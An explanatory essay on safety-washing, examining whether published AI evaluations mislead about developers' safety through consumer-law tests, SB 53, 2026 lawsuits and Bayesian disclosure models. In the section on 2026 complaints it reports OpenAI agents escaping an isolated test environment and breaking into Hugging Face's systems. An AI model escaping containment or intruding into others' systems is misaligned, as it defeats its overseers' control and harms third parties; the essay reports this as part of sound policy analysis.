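# Safety-washing: whether publishing or hosting AI evaluations lends credibility to developers

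## What safety-washing is and who publishes AI evaluations

Safety-washing, also spelled safetywashing, means creating a misleading impression that an AI system is safe or that its developer prioritises safety. The word is modelled on greenwashing, which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Critics first applied it to company slogans, safety teams and research plans. It now also comes up in arguments about the tests that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models, and about the outside organisations that run those tests or post the results on their websites.

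The charge of safety-washing is harder to assess for a test result than for a slogan. A score normally records what happened when somebody gave a model a set of tasks and counted the outcomes. If the publisher reports the count honestly, it is not obvious what could mislead. The word "safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", and some of the standard examples of greenwashing involve true claims.

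### From butterflies to AI

*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the internet forum LessWrong, began with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. According to Scholl, Chevron spends little on the preserve's upkeep but has spent many millions on television advertisements that present it as proof of the company's care for nature. He acknowledged that his source, a critical book on corporate environmental politics, was weak. He had confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist, but had checked the spending figures only for plausibility.

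Scholl's other example was the hotel-room sign that discourages guests from having their towels washed. According to *What Is Greenwashing?*, by the American environmental group NRDC, such a sign gave greenwashing its name. Jay Westerveld, then a student, coined the term in a 1986 essay after staying at a hotel in Fiji that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake. The request also saved the hotel money, and the hotel was expanding near sensitive island ecosystems at the time. Scholl guessed that towel signs do slightly more good than harm and that some of the people who put them up are sincere. He thought the central cases of greenwashing involve deception, but allowed that greenwashing often brings some real benefit.

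Volkswagen is a much more extreme example than the towels. It advertised "clean diesel" cars after installing software that cheated emissions tests in 11 million vehicles, some of which emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. NRDC also lists a subtler form of greenwashing as common, in which a company advertises a legitimate initiative to draw attention away from the harm that makes up most of its business. Chevron's butterflies are an example.

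Scholl applied the idea to AI. He argued that as money and attention flowed into AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, more people would gain by presenting their projects as helpful to it. His one example was a start-up that planned to train models to use every API (an interface through which programs call on one another) and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl thought the project was more likely to do harm than good, though he had talked to nobody at the company and knew its plans only from its website.

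Scholl may not have been the first to use the word "safety-washing". A commenter, jacquesthibs, recalled hearing it often while working in AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps on Slack. Scholl replied that he had searched before posting and found little. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, used the similar term "ethics-washing" and credited it to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May of that year. Wagner complained that companies and governments offered ethics as a soft substitute for law. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team insisted that the company behaved ethically, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

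Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, defines ethics-washing as appearing to take a worry about AI seriously and then dismissing it with "a meaningless kitemark" (a kitemark is a British stamp for products that meet a standard). He compares it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. The comparison is useful because the doctor is a third party who vouches for the patient, whereas in Scholl's examples the company praises itself.

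In January 2023, *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defined the term more fully as misleading people into thinking that products or practices are safe, or that a company makes safety a big priority, when this isn't true. According to the post, a company can choose whichever approach to safety suits it and concentrate on that. It can use the word "safety" for other things the public wants, such as a model that is unbiased and not hateful. It can set up a safety team and feature it in the press, but give it little power. It can also promote the idea that worries about AI are crazy, though this fits the definition poorly, because a company that mocks a worry isn't really claiming to have addressed it. The list doesn't include published tests, but *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later applied the word to safety benchmarks.

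The same post sets out four harms:

- **Confusion.** Terms lose their meaning, and people working on a problem lose sight of what matters. Someone who wants to help the climate ends up concentrating on hotel towels.
- **Accidental harm.** People work for a harmful company, or put money into it, because they have misjudged what it does. Scholl made a similar point under his own post: people conclude that advancing AI capabilities will somehow help safety because an organisation's leaders talk about safety, even where it gets a small fraction of the organisation's resources.
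- **False security.** People who believe that somebody has a danger in hand prepare less for it.
- **Thwarted incentive.** A company that wins public approval with a label has less reason to pay for the substance.

These four harms are reasoned guesses. The post's author disclaimed expertise and measured none of them. The nearest thing to data is a survey by the marketing firm C.O.nxt, which the post cites by way of Vox. It found that animal-welfare and "natural" claims on food packaging made over half of consumers more inclined to buy. This supports the last harm because it suggests that labels increase sales whether or not farms change. All four harms depend on what an audience believes, so they can follow from a misleading impression that nobody intended. False security and thwarted incentive look like the most direct harms from test results. An official who thinks a model has passed a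 safety test may drop a precaution, and a developer with a good reputation for safety has less reason to commission a harder test.

A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out a limit to the analogy with greenwashing. Anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people could use the term "safety-washing" to attack others who merely hold a different view of it.

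### Evaluations, benchmarks and system cards

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Some evaluations are open-ended, such as red-teaming, in which testers try any means they can think of to get harmful behaviour out of a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that standard tasks and metrics let people compare results across models and over time.

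Many benchmarks measure general skill rather than safety. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses the statement that OpenAI's GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH" to show how much a short claim can leave out. The score comes from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and was reported by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. GPT-5 got 99.4% of the answers right on this capability benchmark, which measures skill at mathematics.

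A safety evaluation is meant to help show whether a system could cause harm. In 2025, for example, an international network of government AI safety institutes tested AI agents (models that act through software tools) on tasks, some of which involved fraud, phishing and impersonation. Results on those tasks are evidence about danger to people, whereas a good result in mathematics is not. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues point out that a model can do well on capability benchmarks and still leak sensitive information or repeat stereotypes. High capability can even be grounds for concern, and they note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risk.

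Developers usually publish their test results with a model in a system card, a report that also describes risks and safeguards. People deciding whether to adopt the model commonly rely on those results instead of running their own tests, partly because testing takes computing power. Cards differ in which evaluations they include. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they also differ in how they describe outsiders' role, and often omit methodological details. Outside evaluators typically work under confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see.

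Results also appear in academic papers, on company blogs and on leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models by score. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected roughly 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, so readers had no second report to check it against. The developer was the sole source in 15.1% of cases for benchmarks of agents and 12.5% for general benchmarks, but in only 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The last figure suggests that outsiders do much of the public work on safety benchmarks, but it may understate the developers' share. The collection draws on leaderboards and the output of shared testing software, which probably include outsiders' results more reliably than figures deep in a company's report.

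For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, most of them entirely by third parties. They covered topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, but not biological weapons and similar dangers. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, while third parties covered bias and harmful content more widely and rigorously. But only developers can report with authority on where their training data came from or on the labour of content moderators. In interviews, developers indicated that they give such disclosures low priority unless the information helps them sell the product or comply with a rule.

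### Five roles behind one score

*FLARE-AI* (2026) follows the common practice of sorting evaluations by independence. First-party evaluations are done in-house, second-party evaluations are done under contract to the developer, and third-party evaluations are done independently. These labels are useful, but a single label for a whole evaluation doesn't show who did what. There are five roles: developing the model; writing the test, which includes choosing the tasks and the scoring rule; running it, which takes computing power and access to the model; paying for it; and hosting the test or its results, which lends them a website, a venue or a name. One body may hold all five roles, or they may be split among as many as five.

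*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much institutes' roles in a joint evaluation can differ. In the 2025 exercise on agents, Kenya's AI safety institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, and some of its staff co-authored the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. The researchers found no record of Kenya running a model, though they worked from documents and would have missed an unrecorded run. They found a similar division in the network's other joint exercises, where the lead institutes also ran the models.

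Adan and colleagues define evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and findings, and communicate the findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the means of testing. Evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and sustain the work over time. The source of funding therefore matters as well as the amount. Adan and colleagues count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but credits from a technology provider as only partly under its control, because the provider can take them back. Across the joint exercises and twelve African projects, groups that designed tests without controlling the resources behind them had at most partial independence.

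An invented release shows what the roles mean for a reader. Suppose that a company called Halden launches a model, H-2, which refuses 470 of 500 requests for help with fraud, a score of 94%. The figure could reach the public in any of these ways:

| Role | In Halden's system card | In a contractor's report | On a public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develops the model | Halden | Halden | Halden |
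| Writes the test | Halden | A university | A university |
| Runs the test | Halden | A contractor | Halden |
| Pays for the run | Halden | Halden | Halden |
| Hosts the result | Halden | The contractor | A charity |

The system card depends entirely on Halden, and readers can see that it does. Halden's staff could have picked requests they already knew H-2 would refuse. The contractor's report rules this out because a university wrote the requests, though Halden still chose and paid the contractor. Halden also ran the leaderboard test itself and submitted the result, but the leaderboard looks the most independent of the three because the figure appears on a charity's website beside those of Halden's competitors. If the charity's staff had run the test, one cell of the table would be different, but the web page might look exactly the same.

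The 94% is accurate on every route, but a reader would still be wrong to conclude from it that H-2 is safe, because the model failed to refuse 30 of the 500 requests and nobody tested it on anything except fraud. If Halden had sent in a mathematics score instead, and the charity were well known for its work on AI safety, visitors might still think better of Halden's safety record even though nobody had tested for any harm.

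True, published results can in principle mislead people about safety, just as a real butterfly preserve can mislead people about an oil company. Whether the host shares the responsibility is more contentious. A charity could say in its defence that it didn't write, run or pay for the test, and so contributed nothing to the score. But it did add its name, and if visitors trust Halden more than they would have after reading the same figure in Halden's own card, the charity's name made the difference. The charity could answer that it only lists results, and that without such lists the figure would sit in a company report with nothing beside it for comparison. That answer is much stronger if the charity tells visitors that Halden ran the test.

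## What has to be shown before a release counts as safety-washing

A critic who accuses Halden, or the charity that lists its score, of safety-washing is claiming that a particular release gave people a wrong idea about safety and that somebody is to blame for it. Six questions, taken in order, help to test the accusation. They draw heavily on consumer law, which has dealt with true but misleading advertisements for decades.

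1. What does the release say or imply about safety? The critic should be able to write the claim down as an ordinary reader would put it after a quick look. Headlines, charts and the host's name all count, as well as the text. For a mathematics score in a table of mathematics scores the answer is usually "nothing", and the accusation fails.
2. Is that impression false or unsupported? H-2 might turn out to be perfectly safe. A claim that it is safe would still be unsupported if the only evidence were 500 requests about fraud.
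3. Would it matter to a reader's decision? The harms that people attribute to safety-washing, such as false security, need somebody who acts on the wrong impression. A bank choosing a model would care whether H-2 helps fraudsters, but probably not whether the test had 500 requests or 490.
4. Who gains? If the charity misprinted 470 refusals as 47, it would mislead its visitors, but Halden would be the victim. In safety-washing the developer gets credit that it hasn't earned. The host may gain too, in visitors or donations.
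5. Did the publisher know that readers would get the wrong idea, or should it have known? Halden's staff know what they tested. The charity's staff may have copied a number without knowing where it came from, though they could have asked.
6. Could the publisher have corrected the impression, and did it fail to? A line saying "fraud requests only, run by the developer" costs almost nothing.

A release is misleading if it creates a false or unsupported impression on a point that affects decisions, whoever is at fault. To call it safety-washing, a critic should also show that the developer benefits, and that the publisher knew of the error, should have known of it, or left it in place after being told. Otherwise, critics could accuse a publisher of safety-washing over a misunderstanding it could not have foreseen.

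### Intent and effect

People who argue about safety-washing often rely on one of two simpler tests: whether the publisher meant to mislead (an intent test) or whether readers end up misled (an effect test). Halden's score shows how the two tests can give different results. The company could announce its 470 refusals under the headline "H-2 refuses 94% of fraud requests" or under "University test shows H-2 is safe". Both announcements would report the same true score.

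Suppose a press officer wrote the "safe" headline in good faith, assuming that a model that refuses to help with fraud would refuse every other harmful request. Under an intent test she did nothing wrong, yet her readers are as badly informed as if she had lied. A company could also protect itself under this test by keeping its press office ignorant, for example by separating it from the people who run the evaluations. Outsiders can rarely prove intent without seeing internal messages.

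An intent test can also wrongly condemn a company whose customers have not been misled. Halden's chief executive might choose the fraud headline hoping that customers will take "fraud" to stand for every kind of harm. Under an intent test, that would be safety-washing even if every customer read the headline correctly.

An effect test gives the better answer in both cases, but it has its own problems. Among a million readers of the fraud headline, some will conclude that H-2 is safe in general. If every mistaken reader counted, almost any published score would be safety-washing, including the most careful. A news site might also shorten the headline to "H-2 is safe", which would make Halden guilty over words it never wrote. The critic would need evidence of what readers believed, which usually means a survey that nobody has carried out. A pure effect test also doesn't distinguish between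 a press officer who fixes her headline within the hour and one who leaves it up for a year.

A better rule would be to count a release as safety-washing if it is likely to mislead a sensible reader, and to treat what the publisher knew as further evidence. American consumer law comes close to this.

### The FTC's deception standard

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983) sets out a test for deception based on the agency's past cases. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do about a product. Two commissioners dissented from the statement, but the FTC (2016) repeated the test in a policy on advertising.

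"Likely to mislead" means the FTC doesn't have to prove anybody was deceived. It looks at the overall impression an advertisement makes. The label on Listerine mouthwash, for example, said it killed germs by the million right before mentioning colds and sore throats. The FTC found that together the two statements implied Listerine could prevent or cure colds. Putting a fraud score next to the word "safe" could mislead people in much the same way.

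The FTC's case against Litton Industries is closer to a published evaluation. Litton advertised surveys of service technicians under a headline that misdescribed whom it had surveyed. It disclosed in small print that the surveys covered only agencies it had authorised, but the FTC held that this didn't correct the headline. In the same case, the FTC accepted small print for a qualification of minor relevance. In another case, it excused a possibly misleading headline for a contest because people had to read the full text to enter. People can adopt an AI model without opening its system card, so a note deep in the card that H-2's test covered only fraud probably wouldn't correct a headline calling the model safe.

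The reasonable-consumer requirement protects publishers from being blamed for far-fetched readings. In the FTC's example, calling a pastry "Danish" isn't deceptive just because a few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The FTC also considers the audience, judging a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. A bare table of scores might therefore be acceptable in a technical paper but deceptive in an advertisement to parents.

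If a release makes no claim about safety, a critic needs some evidence that people infer one. The FTC once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods on sale in Alaska. Its staff had argued that buyers would assume Alaska natives had made the goods by hand, but hadn't shown that buyers did assume this. Similarly, a page on an AI safety charity's website that lists a mathematics score contains nothing false, so a critic would need some evidence that visitors take the listing as a sign of safety. That evidence might be easy to get, for instance by asking a few dozen visitors, but a critic who hasn't looked for it is only guessing.

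Intent isn't one of the three requirements, but it makes a case easier to prove, because the FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it. The FTC also presumes that a missing fact was material if the seller knew, or should have known, that buyers needed it. It generally presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material too. It treats advertising without a reasonable basis as deceptive, because an objective claim implies that the seller has evidence for it. In a 1964 statement on cigarettes, the FTC held sellers responsible for false impressions that arise from a product's nature or appearance, unless the sellers take adequate steps to correct them. A late correction may not help if the seller got the buyer's attention by deception.

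By this standard, the "safe" headline is probably deceptive even if the press officer was sincere, and the fraud headline is probably fine. But the standard has a serious gap for AI because it protects consumers, and an official who drops a precaution after misreading a system card isn't acting as a consumer. The FTC also limited its 2016 policy to commercial speech, so a university's paper or a charity's free leaderboard might fall outside such rules even where it misleads people.

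The FTC's Green Guides explain how the agency applies the deception standard to environmental marketing, but they have no legal force of their own. The 2012 edition advises sellers to name a specific benefit and avoid unqualified claims such as "eco-friendly", because buyers read so many benefits into those claims that a seller could hardly support them all. In one example, a manufacturer raises the recycled fibre in a rug from 2% to 3% and advertises the rug as having 50% more recycled content than before. The claim is true, but it suggests a large improvement. According to the guides, a seal of approval that doesn't state its basis is likely to suggest a general environmental benefit, and a seller who uses a seal still needs evidence for whatever it leads buyers to believe. "Safe" is at least as vague as "eco-friendly", and by the same reasoning a developer that displays an evaluator's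 logo would need to explain what the evaluator tested.

### California's rule on misleading statements

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

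The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Halden's fraud headline falls outside this definition. The "safe" headline is harder to classify. A prosecutor could argue that it implies there is no catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specify whether such a general word counts as a statement about catastrophic risk.

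SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone is no defence. Halden's press officer acted in good faith, but it's doubtful that she acted reasonably, since she could have asked a colleague what the test covered. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exception among amendments that softened the bill. Another amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer starts to count as large. The penalties apply only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them.

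The rule doesn't cover hosts or outside evaluators. It also refers only to statements, whereas the FTC's standard expressly includes omissions. A developer worried about liability might therefore say less about catastrophic risk, which would leave the public worse informed. SB 53 limits that option for large developers, who must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. But they can still keep quiet about the risk in interviews and blog posts, where many people form their impressions.

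### Complaints and investigations in 2026

In an early accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the high-risk threshold but that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said that the safeguards were needed only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for long periods, and that it had explained this in the safety report released with the model. That explanation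 supports OpenAI's claim to good faith, but it is weaker evidence that the public had understood the promise that way before the release.

The FTC confirmed a much broader investigation on 30 September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), an agency spokesperson confirmed that the probe covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies but declined to comment further. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites a senior official who said the FTC is looking at alleged unfair or deceptive acts and at potential harms to consumers. Unfairness and deception are separate grounds, and a company can treat consumers unfairly without telling them anything false, so the confirmation didn't establish that the FTC was examining safety claims. The agency also hadn't said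 whether it had found any violation, as Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. Citing one unnamed source, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards. If the source is right, the request for marketing materials is the best sign that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The source also said that demands to third-party AI organisations would follow. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a blog post relaying a CBS News report, names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as one organisation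 the FTC planned to ask for information. Such a request doesn't make METR a suspect, since an evaluator's files could show what a developer had learned about a model before advertising it as safe.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Fortune, 2026). Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), they allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its dangers, and they want courts to forbid misleading safety claims. OpenAI answered that no system is perfect, and that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them. The states accuse the company of "knowingly" misleading the public (Field, *Eight States Sue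 OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks*, 2026), but the FTC's standard wouldn't require them to prove that it did so knowingly.

California's suit of 16 November is the closest to the subject of evaluations, because it partly concerns what OpenAI told the public about its testing. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents were getting out. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Such an assurance can raise trust in a developer's whole testing programme even if every score it publishes is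 accurate.

Bonta's allegation is strong on some of the six questions. OpenAI's claim about strict controls is explicit and concerns safety, and people who believed it would have had more reason to trust the company. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", which bears on whether OpenAI should have known better. But the break-in alone doesn't prove that the assurances were false when OpenAI gave them, since strict controls can fail. Whether they were false depends on what the warning signs were and who saw them. OpenAI can also point to corrections. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that since the incident the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and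 strengthened its safeguards. He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If so, that doesn't make OpenAI's assurances more accurate, though other labs' assurances may deserve the same scrutiny.

### The objection that the label is a weapon

One commenter on the 2023 post about safety-washing warned that people could turn the term against anyone with a different view of safety. The commenter's example was a researcher who takes AI's dangers seriously, including deaths from faulty weapons or medical diagnoses, but finds the arguments that AI could destroy humanity flimsy. She directs her team to work on the nearer dangers and calls the work AI safety. The commenter, who shared her opinion, thought that label was accurate but expected others to accuse her of safety-washing.

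The post's author conceded the worry was a good one but doubted that AI was so different from the older cases, since people also disagree about what counts as humane farming or good climate policy. She had proposed that people name the risk they mean, using terms such as "existential safety" for preventing human extinction and comparable disasters. The commenter liked this idea.

The proposal works well for the imagined researcher. If she says her work prevents faulty diagnoses, nobody can fairly accuse her of misleading them about extinction. Critics can still say she has chosen the wrong problem, but that is an argument about priorities. Halden's fraud headline avoids the accusation for the same reason. The proposal also resembles the Green Guides' advice to replace "eco-friendly" with a particular benefit, and the way SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by numbers of people and dollars.

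A company can name a risk precisely and still make misleading claims about it. Another commenter in the same discussion accused the big AI companies of "existential safety washing", arguing that critics had been too easily placated by the existence of teams devoted to existential risk. A company can have such a team and give it little power. People can also disagree about what a company promised, as the two sides did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, even though OpenAI had named the risk and set a written threshold for it.

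Naming the risk at least gives both sides something definite to check. A critic can quote the claim, look for tests that support it, and call it unsupported if there are none, without first having to say which approach to safety is correct. People who disagree completely about how to prevent an AI catastrophe can still agree that testing a model on 500 requests for help with fraud provides very little evidence about the risk of one.

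## How far publishing an evaluation should raise trust in a developer

Halden's 94% is evidence about how H-2 handles requests for help with fraud. Halden's decision to publish it may also be evidence about Halden, since a company that tests its models and publishes the results seems more likely to take safety seriously than one that does neither. But careless companies publish test results too, and the more often they do, the less anyone can conclude from publication.

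### Updating on the fact of publication

Suppose a reader wants to know whether Halden's safety practice is adequate, meaning that the company looks for serious dangers in its models and acts on what it finds. Before she sees any results, she puts the probability at 0.40. Bayes' rule gives the probability she should hold afterwards. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

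posterior odds = prior odds × (probability that an adequate developer would publish ÷ probability that an inadequate one would)

Her prior odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. If adequate developers publish evaluations with probability 0.9 and inadequate ones with probability 0.6, the ratio in brackets is 1.5. Her odds rise to 1, a probability of 0.50. She should trust Halden somewhat more than before, but its practice is still as likely to be inadequate as adequate.

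If both kinds of developer publish equally often, the ratio is 1 and her probability stays at 0.40. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral because it leaves every prior belief unchanged. A law that requires publication can make it a more neutral signal. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer that publishes a risk summary mostly shows that it obeys the law, so a reader has to judge the company by the summary's contents.

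Now suppose Halden signs a contract, before anyone knows the results, that allows an outside evaluator to publish whatever it finds. An inadequate developer has much more to fear from signing than an adequate one. If adequate developers would sign with probability 0.8 and inadequate ones with probability 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the reader's probability that Halden is adequate rises to about 0.73.

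| What the reader learns about Halden | Probability if adequate | Probability if inadequate | Ratio | Reader's new probability that Halden is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It published an evaluation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| It published, and all developers do so equally often | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.40 |
| It published nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| It agreed in advance to publication of adverse findings | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.73 |

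With these numbers, not publishing should lower the reader's trust far more than publishing raises it, because most developers publish. She also shouldn't multiply 1.5 by 4 when Halden signs the contract, since a developer that agrees to let bad results be published has already agreed to publication.

The probabilities are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain because someone would first have to establish which developers are careless. Even without them, the rule is useful for reminding readers to ask whether a careless developer would have published the same thing. People are more inclined to ask this about a careful developer.

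### Capability benchmarks

A developer with poor safety practice would usually publish a high mathematics score too, whether on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, or on an easier test, because a high score helps sell the model. If developers with adequate and inadequate safety practice are equally likely to publish the score, its publication is no evidence about safety. A visitor who sees Halden's score on an AI safety charity's website and raises their probability that Halden's safety practice is adequate from 0.40 to 0.50 has no good reason for the increase. This holds even if the score is accurate and the test is hard to cheat on, since those qualities only make the score better evidence of mathematical ability.

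The two kinds of developer might not be equally likely to publish. Large companies, for example, may both publish more scores and employ more safety staff. But a small difference in publication rates justifies very little increase in trust. If the probabilities of publishing were 0.95 and 0.90, the visitor should raise her estimate from 0.40 to about 0.41, and if she already knew that Halden was large, she should probably not change it at all. The relationship could also be reversed, since a company racing to build the most capable model may publish every mathematics record it sets and neglect safety.

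### Selective reporting

A developer chooses which results to publish as well as whether to publish any. Suppose Halden's model H-2 is inadequate but passes any given safety test with probability 0.3. If Halden runs five independent tests, the probability that H-2 fails all of them is 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so the probability that it passes at least one is about 0.83. Halden can then publish that pass without writing anything false.

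How much the pass should raise the reader's trust depends on how likely an adequate model was to pass. Suppose an adequate model passes each test with probability 0.9, and the reader starts with a probability of 0.40 that H-2 is adequate. If Halden had committed itself to a single test and H-2 passed, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3, and her probability would rise to 0.67. If Halden ran five tests and chose a pass to publish, an adequate model would almost certainly have passed at least one, but an inadequate model would also have done so 83% of the time. The ratio falls to about 1.2, and her probability rises only to 0.44. Halden could publish the same sentence in both cases. If Halden had reported that H-2 passed all five tests, her probability would rise above 0.99.

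These figures depend on the tests being independent. A model that refuses fraud requests in one test will probably refuse them in another, and if all five tests always gave the same result, running the extra four wouldn't improve Halden's chances. Picking which result to publish helps most when the tests cover unrelated dangers, which is also when a pass on one test is the weakest evidence about the others.

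Milgrom analysed a similar problem, in which a salesman has several facts about his product but the buyer has time for only a few. The salesman shows the most favourable ones. A buyer who understands this assumes that the facts he left out are no better than the worst one he showed, so she isn't fooled. If Halden published two results out of five, a reader could apply the same reasoning to the other three, but only if she knew they existed.

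### When silence should count against a developer

If buyers assume that sellers hide bad news, a seller who cannot lie does best to reveal everything he knows. Milgrom and another economist, Sanford Grossman, both published this much stronger result in 1981. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) illustrates it with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can say as little as he likes, but he may not lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. He therefore does best to give the exact number, even when it is low and he has no competitors.

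Applied to Halden, the argument would be that a company with good results on biological weapons would publish them, so a company that publishes nothing on the subject must have bad ones. Regulators would hardly need to compel anyone to publish. But the result depends on several conditions, and AI evaluations often fail to meet them:

- **Buyers can check the claim.** Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anybody can verify cheaply, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. "H-2 refused 470 of these 500 requests" is more like the diamond's weight, provided that outsiders can obtain the requests and the model. "H-2 is safe" is more like the boast.
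- **Disclosure costs nothing.** A developer may keep back the details of a test on biological weapons because they would help somebody build one. It may also want to protect trade secrets, or to spare its staff the work. All of these are innocent reasons for silence, and a careless developer can offer them too.
- **Buyers know what the seller knows.** Milgrom pointed out that his model lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." A reader of a system card usually can't tell whether a missing result was bad or whether nobody ran the test.
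- **Buyers draw the harsh conclusion.** The seller has no reason to reveal that his box is empty if customers assume that an unlabelled box holds an average number of apples.

The third condition can make a large difference. Suppose that 60% of developers never test whether their models can help with biological weapons, 20% test and publish a good result, and 20% test and hide a bad one. Only a quarter of the 80% who publish nothing are hiding a bad result, so a reader who assumes that all of them are will be wrong three times out of four. She may still think badly of a developer that never ran the test, but for a different reason. If readers judged developers harshly for hiding bad results but leniently for not testing, developers would have an incentive not to test.

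An experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) provides evidence against the fourth condition. Participants played a simple game in which senders could reveal private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Readers of AI evaluations get very little such feedback, since they may not learn for years, if ever, what a developer left out of a system card. Regulators and corporate buyers may be more suspicious than laboratory participants, but the result gives some reason to think that selective publication benefits developers.

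### Costly signals

If readers can't draw conclusions from a developer's silence, they can look for actions that a careless developer would find too burdensome to copy. Economists call such an action a costly signal. In Michael Spence's standard example, talented workers use higher education to show employers their talent. This works if studying is easier for talented people, so that less talented people don't find the same degree worthwhile.

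Publishing an evaluation should raise trust in a developer to the extent that doing so would cost a careless developer more than a careful one. If an evaluation costs every developer $5 million, a rich but careless developer can buy one as easily as a careful developer can. A contract that lets the evaluator publish adverse findings has a higher expected cost for the careless developer. Suppose a bad finding would cost Halden $50 million in lost business and signing would bring it $20 million in goodwill. If Halden's practice is adequate and the chance of a bad finding is 10%, it expects to lose $5 million and should sign. If its practice is inadequate and the chance is 70%, it expects to lose $35 million and should refuse. Signing therefore distinguishes developers with adequate practice from those without it, as long as the evaluator is competent enough to find the problems and free to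 publish them, which partly depends on who pays it.

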